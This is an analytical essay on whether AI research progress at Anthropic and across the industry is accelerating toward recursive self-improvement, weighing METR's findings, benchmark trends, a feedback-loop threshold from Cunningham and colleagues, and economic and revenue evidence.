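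Anthropic's statement of 10 November that it had met the threshold adds less evidence than it seems to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and on future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, but the later one is partly a forecast based on measurements of progress, so it cannot confirm those measurements.

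METR's findings surprised some of the people who follow AI most closely. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Their errors slightly support the prediction claim, although one company over one year is too little evidence to show that forecasts are getting worse. Rodriguez reports that the assessment led some experts to expect recursive self-improvement sooner, though thezvi hardly changed his view because he had already expected such a result. The experts' revisions count a little against the idea that culture alone maintains the belief.

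### Why public and internal figures disagree

Public measurements show less acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best score of any released model rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, with no lasting change like the one in Anthropic's internal scores. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make that interpretation hard to maintain.

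A delay between finishing a model and releasing it could explain part of the difference. Suppose a company's internal scores rise by 29 points a year and it releases every model two months after finishing it. The public scores then run two months behind but rise just as fast. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public scores reflect only nine months of progress, or about 22 points. To cut the public rise to 14 points, the delay would have to grow by about six months in a single year, so delay alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

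The two series also measure different things. The public index tracks whichever company is ahead, so one company can catch up rapidly without changing the slope. Anthropic's series tracks a single company using that company's version of the index, which may give more weight to tasks its models have trained for. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 with other companies' models fits this explanation because it lies between the public and internal results.

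The internal series is more relevant to the runaway claim because researchers use their company's best models to build the next ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies can run their models with far more computing power than ordinary customers can. The companies may therefore benefit from a feedback loop that doesn't show up in public tests. Public models are a better guide to how soon AI will affect everyone else.

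METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, has been growing faster, even for public models. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The essay attributes the faster growth largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies had used little of their computing power for this method, so they could increase its share quickly. A share that rises from 1% to 50% grows 50-fold, but after that it can only double. The essay therefore predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027.

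Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, but that by November these skills were also becoming harder to measure. Slower growth in the time horizon could therefore mean that progress had slowed or that METR had run out of sufficiently difficult tasks.

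### How strong the feedback loop has to be

Neither a doubled pace nor a shorter doubling time shows whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published a test for this in September. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if its growth rate rises without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training computing. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.) The condition is

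return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI ability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year, so a given level of ability needs a third as much training computing as it did a year earlier. Research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1, which corresponds to λ equal to β in Jones's equation.

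The last term comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the computing used to train them. A 1% increase in computing raises the score by about 0.065 points, so each doubling adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% gain in software efficiency has the same effect. On their scale for AI ability, this gives a value of 6.5.

The remaining term, the effect of AI ability on research effort, is the least well known. Putting in the other two values gives

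1 × (effect on research effort) × 6.5 > 1

so the effect has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, every one-point gain in ECI has to raise research effort by at least 15%. The reason is that gaining a point requires roughly 15% more efficient software. With a return of 1, that also makes the next percentage gain about 15% harder to achieve. If the better AI supplies 15% more research effort, the pace stays the same, and if it supplies more, the pace rises.

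This is a demanding requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's whole research effort 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues look back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

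4^(1/16) = 1.09

or about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. At 15% a point, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' estimates and covers only their work, not the whole research process. It is also for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If the true gain were 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey of technical workers, each point would have added only 2–4%. The feedback loop would then need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain acceleration.

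The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The table uses four published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, all cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and assumes in each case that research effort triples every year.

| Software efficiency each year | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
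| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of the return, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But the return could just as well be lower than estimated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, while efficiency still only triples, the return falls to 0.5 and the threshold rises to about 31%.

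The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the gain per point rose from zero in proportion to the number of points, an average of 9% would mean that the latest point added about 17%, which is above the central threshold. Nobody has shown that the gains followed this pattern, but Cunningham and colleagues believe that they have been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

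### What the November findings add to the calculation

METR's assessment has newer numbers for the calculation. Employees said their productivity had doubled between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. If the two models are three months apart and Anthropic's scores rose at 29 points a year, the newer one scores about seven points higher, so productivity rose by about 10% per point. If they are two months apart, the figure is 15%. Both results assume that a point on Anthropic's index is worth the same as a point on Epoch AI's, and that employees overestimated their productivity by the same factor each time.

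Software progress may have sped up by more than the doubled overall pace suggests. With the values that Cunningham and colleagues use, tripling software efficiency every year adds about 7 ECI points a year. Training computing has grown about 4.5-fold a year across the industry, which adds about 10 points. The total of 17 is close to Anthropic's old trend. If the total becomes 1.9 times as large, or about 32 points, and computing still adds 10, software has to add 22, about three times as much as before.

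This makes METR's finding more impressive, but it does not show that Anthropic has passed the threshold. The condition describes what would happen if staff and computing stopped growing, and at Anthropic both continued to grow. METR also fitted one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one afterwards. Those lines show a single increase in a steady pace, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration the pace would keep rising. This makes METR's evidence of further recent rises especially important, but a few months of data cannot establish a lasting trend.

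AI also seems to be contributing to harder parts of research than writing code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in an AI research project. Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. This result supports the runaway claim more directly than a general test score does. But the test covers only individual decisions, and researchers also have to choose which projects are worth starting.

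### Why an acceleration could fade

An acceleration that sustains itself today may not last. AI helps with some parts of research more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce only a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, training still needs 50.5% of the original computing. Progress is rapid at first, then nearly stops once the improved process uses so little computing that further gains barely reduce the total.

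Some improvements also have low limits. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its output. AI may also use up the easy improvements, like the easy fish in Thorstad's pond, and a year of unusually fast progress could consist largely of these.

Better software may also depend on more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a new algorithm would be useless until a company had enough computing power to benefit from it. AI could then discover better methods for years without making models much more capable. Alternatively, researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies paid them to improve those runs.

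Supplying that hardware could become harder. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Research spending might also grow too fast for the economy to sustain. These obstacles don't contradict METR's finding, because METR looked only 12 months ahead and focused on one company.

Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that its research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Good's argument suggests that an explosion would follow, but in the model it follows only if the three terms multiply to more than 1.

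### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Counting discoveries is one way to measure progress without relying on a company's benchmarks. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to study whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records are especially relevant because they concern finished results, but they are hard to interpret. AI may find many flaws in old software because nobody had the time to look for them. The number of discoveries would then rise sharply and fall once AI had found most of the flaws.

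Of these discoveries, only the algorithms clearly help to improve AI itself. A proof of an old conjecture may be a great achievement, but it need not make the next model easier to build. Faster discovery in mathematics therefore shows that AI has become more capable, while finding better training methods more quickly would also be relevant to the feedback loop.

The wider economy shows little sign of accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year. That is far below the 20% annual growth that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity.

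This is strong evidence against an economic explosion in 2026 and weak evidence against a loop inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" ability, which helps improve AI software, from "broad" ability, which helps the rest of the economy. Narrow ability can accelerate without broad ability, perhaps because AI learns faster from tasks whose answers a computer can check than from ordinary office work. Output statistics also miss some of the benefits. One experiment they cite found that consumers value chatbots at substantially more than companies earn from them.

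The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, has grown faster each year. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. On its own, this looks like super-exponential growth.

Todd also gives a simpler explanation. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. The table shows the effect for two imaginary companies with constant growth rates.

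| Year | Company A, growing 3.5-fold | Company B, growing 10-fold | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | |
| 1 | 350 | 100 | 450 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 1,225 | 1,000 | 2,225 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 4,288 | 10,000 | 14,288 | 6.4-fold |

The total's growth rate rises even though neither company's does, and it can never exceed tenfold a year. Hanson's series of exponentials produced a similar effect in the history of world output. Revenue is also a poor measure of AI ability because it depends on prices and on how many customers use the product.

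### What could follow a doubled pace

A doubled pace is compatible with a later plateau, exponential growth or an explosion. The table shows how many more points Anthropic's models would gain after October 2026 in each case, starting from their recent pace of 29 points a year. In the second column, the pace falls smoothly by half every year. The last column assumes a singularity in October 2028, a date chosen only as an example, and the pace rises in inverse proportion to the time left before it.

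| Months after October 2026 | Pace halves every year | Pace stays the same | Pace heads for a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 21 | 29 | 40 |
| 24 | 31 | 58 | infinite |

After three months, the highest and lowest figures differ by only about one point. dprkay notes that the models within each of two Anthropic pairs differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, even though each pair was apparently made from the same underlying model. A single new release in early 2027 therefore could not show which path the company was on. A year of releases could, if the tests remained difficult enough and Anthropic published scores for its internal models.

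The measurements are relevant to the runaway claim but not to the infinity claim, since the last column becomes infinite only because its formula continues unchanged to levels that no model has reached. Any of the three paths might satisfy the runaway claim. Each ECI point corresponds to a fixed percentage gain in effective computing, which combines hardware and software efficiency. A constant gain of 29 points a year is therefore exponential growth, multiplying effective computing about 87-fold each year. Even if the pace halved every year, the models would eventually gain another 42 points, or more than 600 times as much effective computing. ECI scores alone cannot show how far above human ability that would take them.
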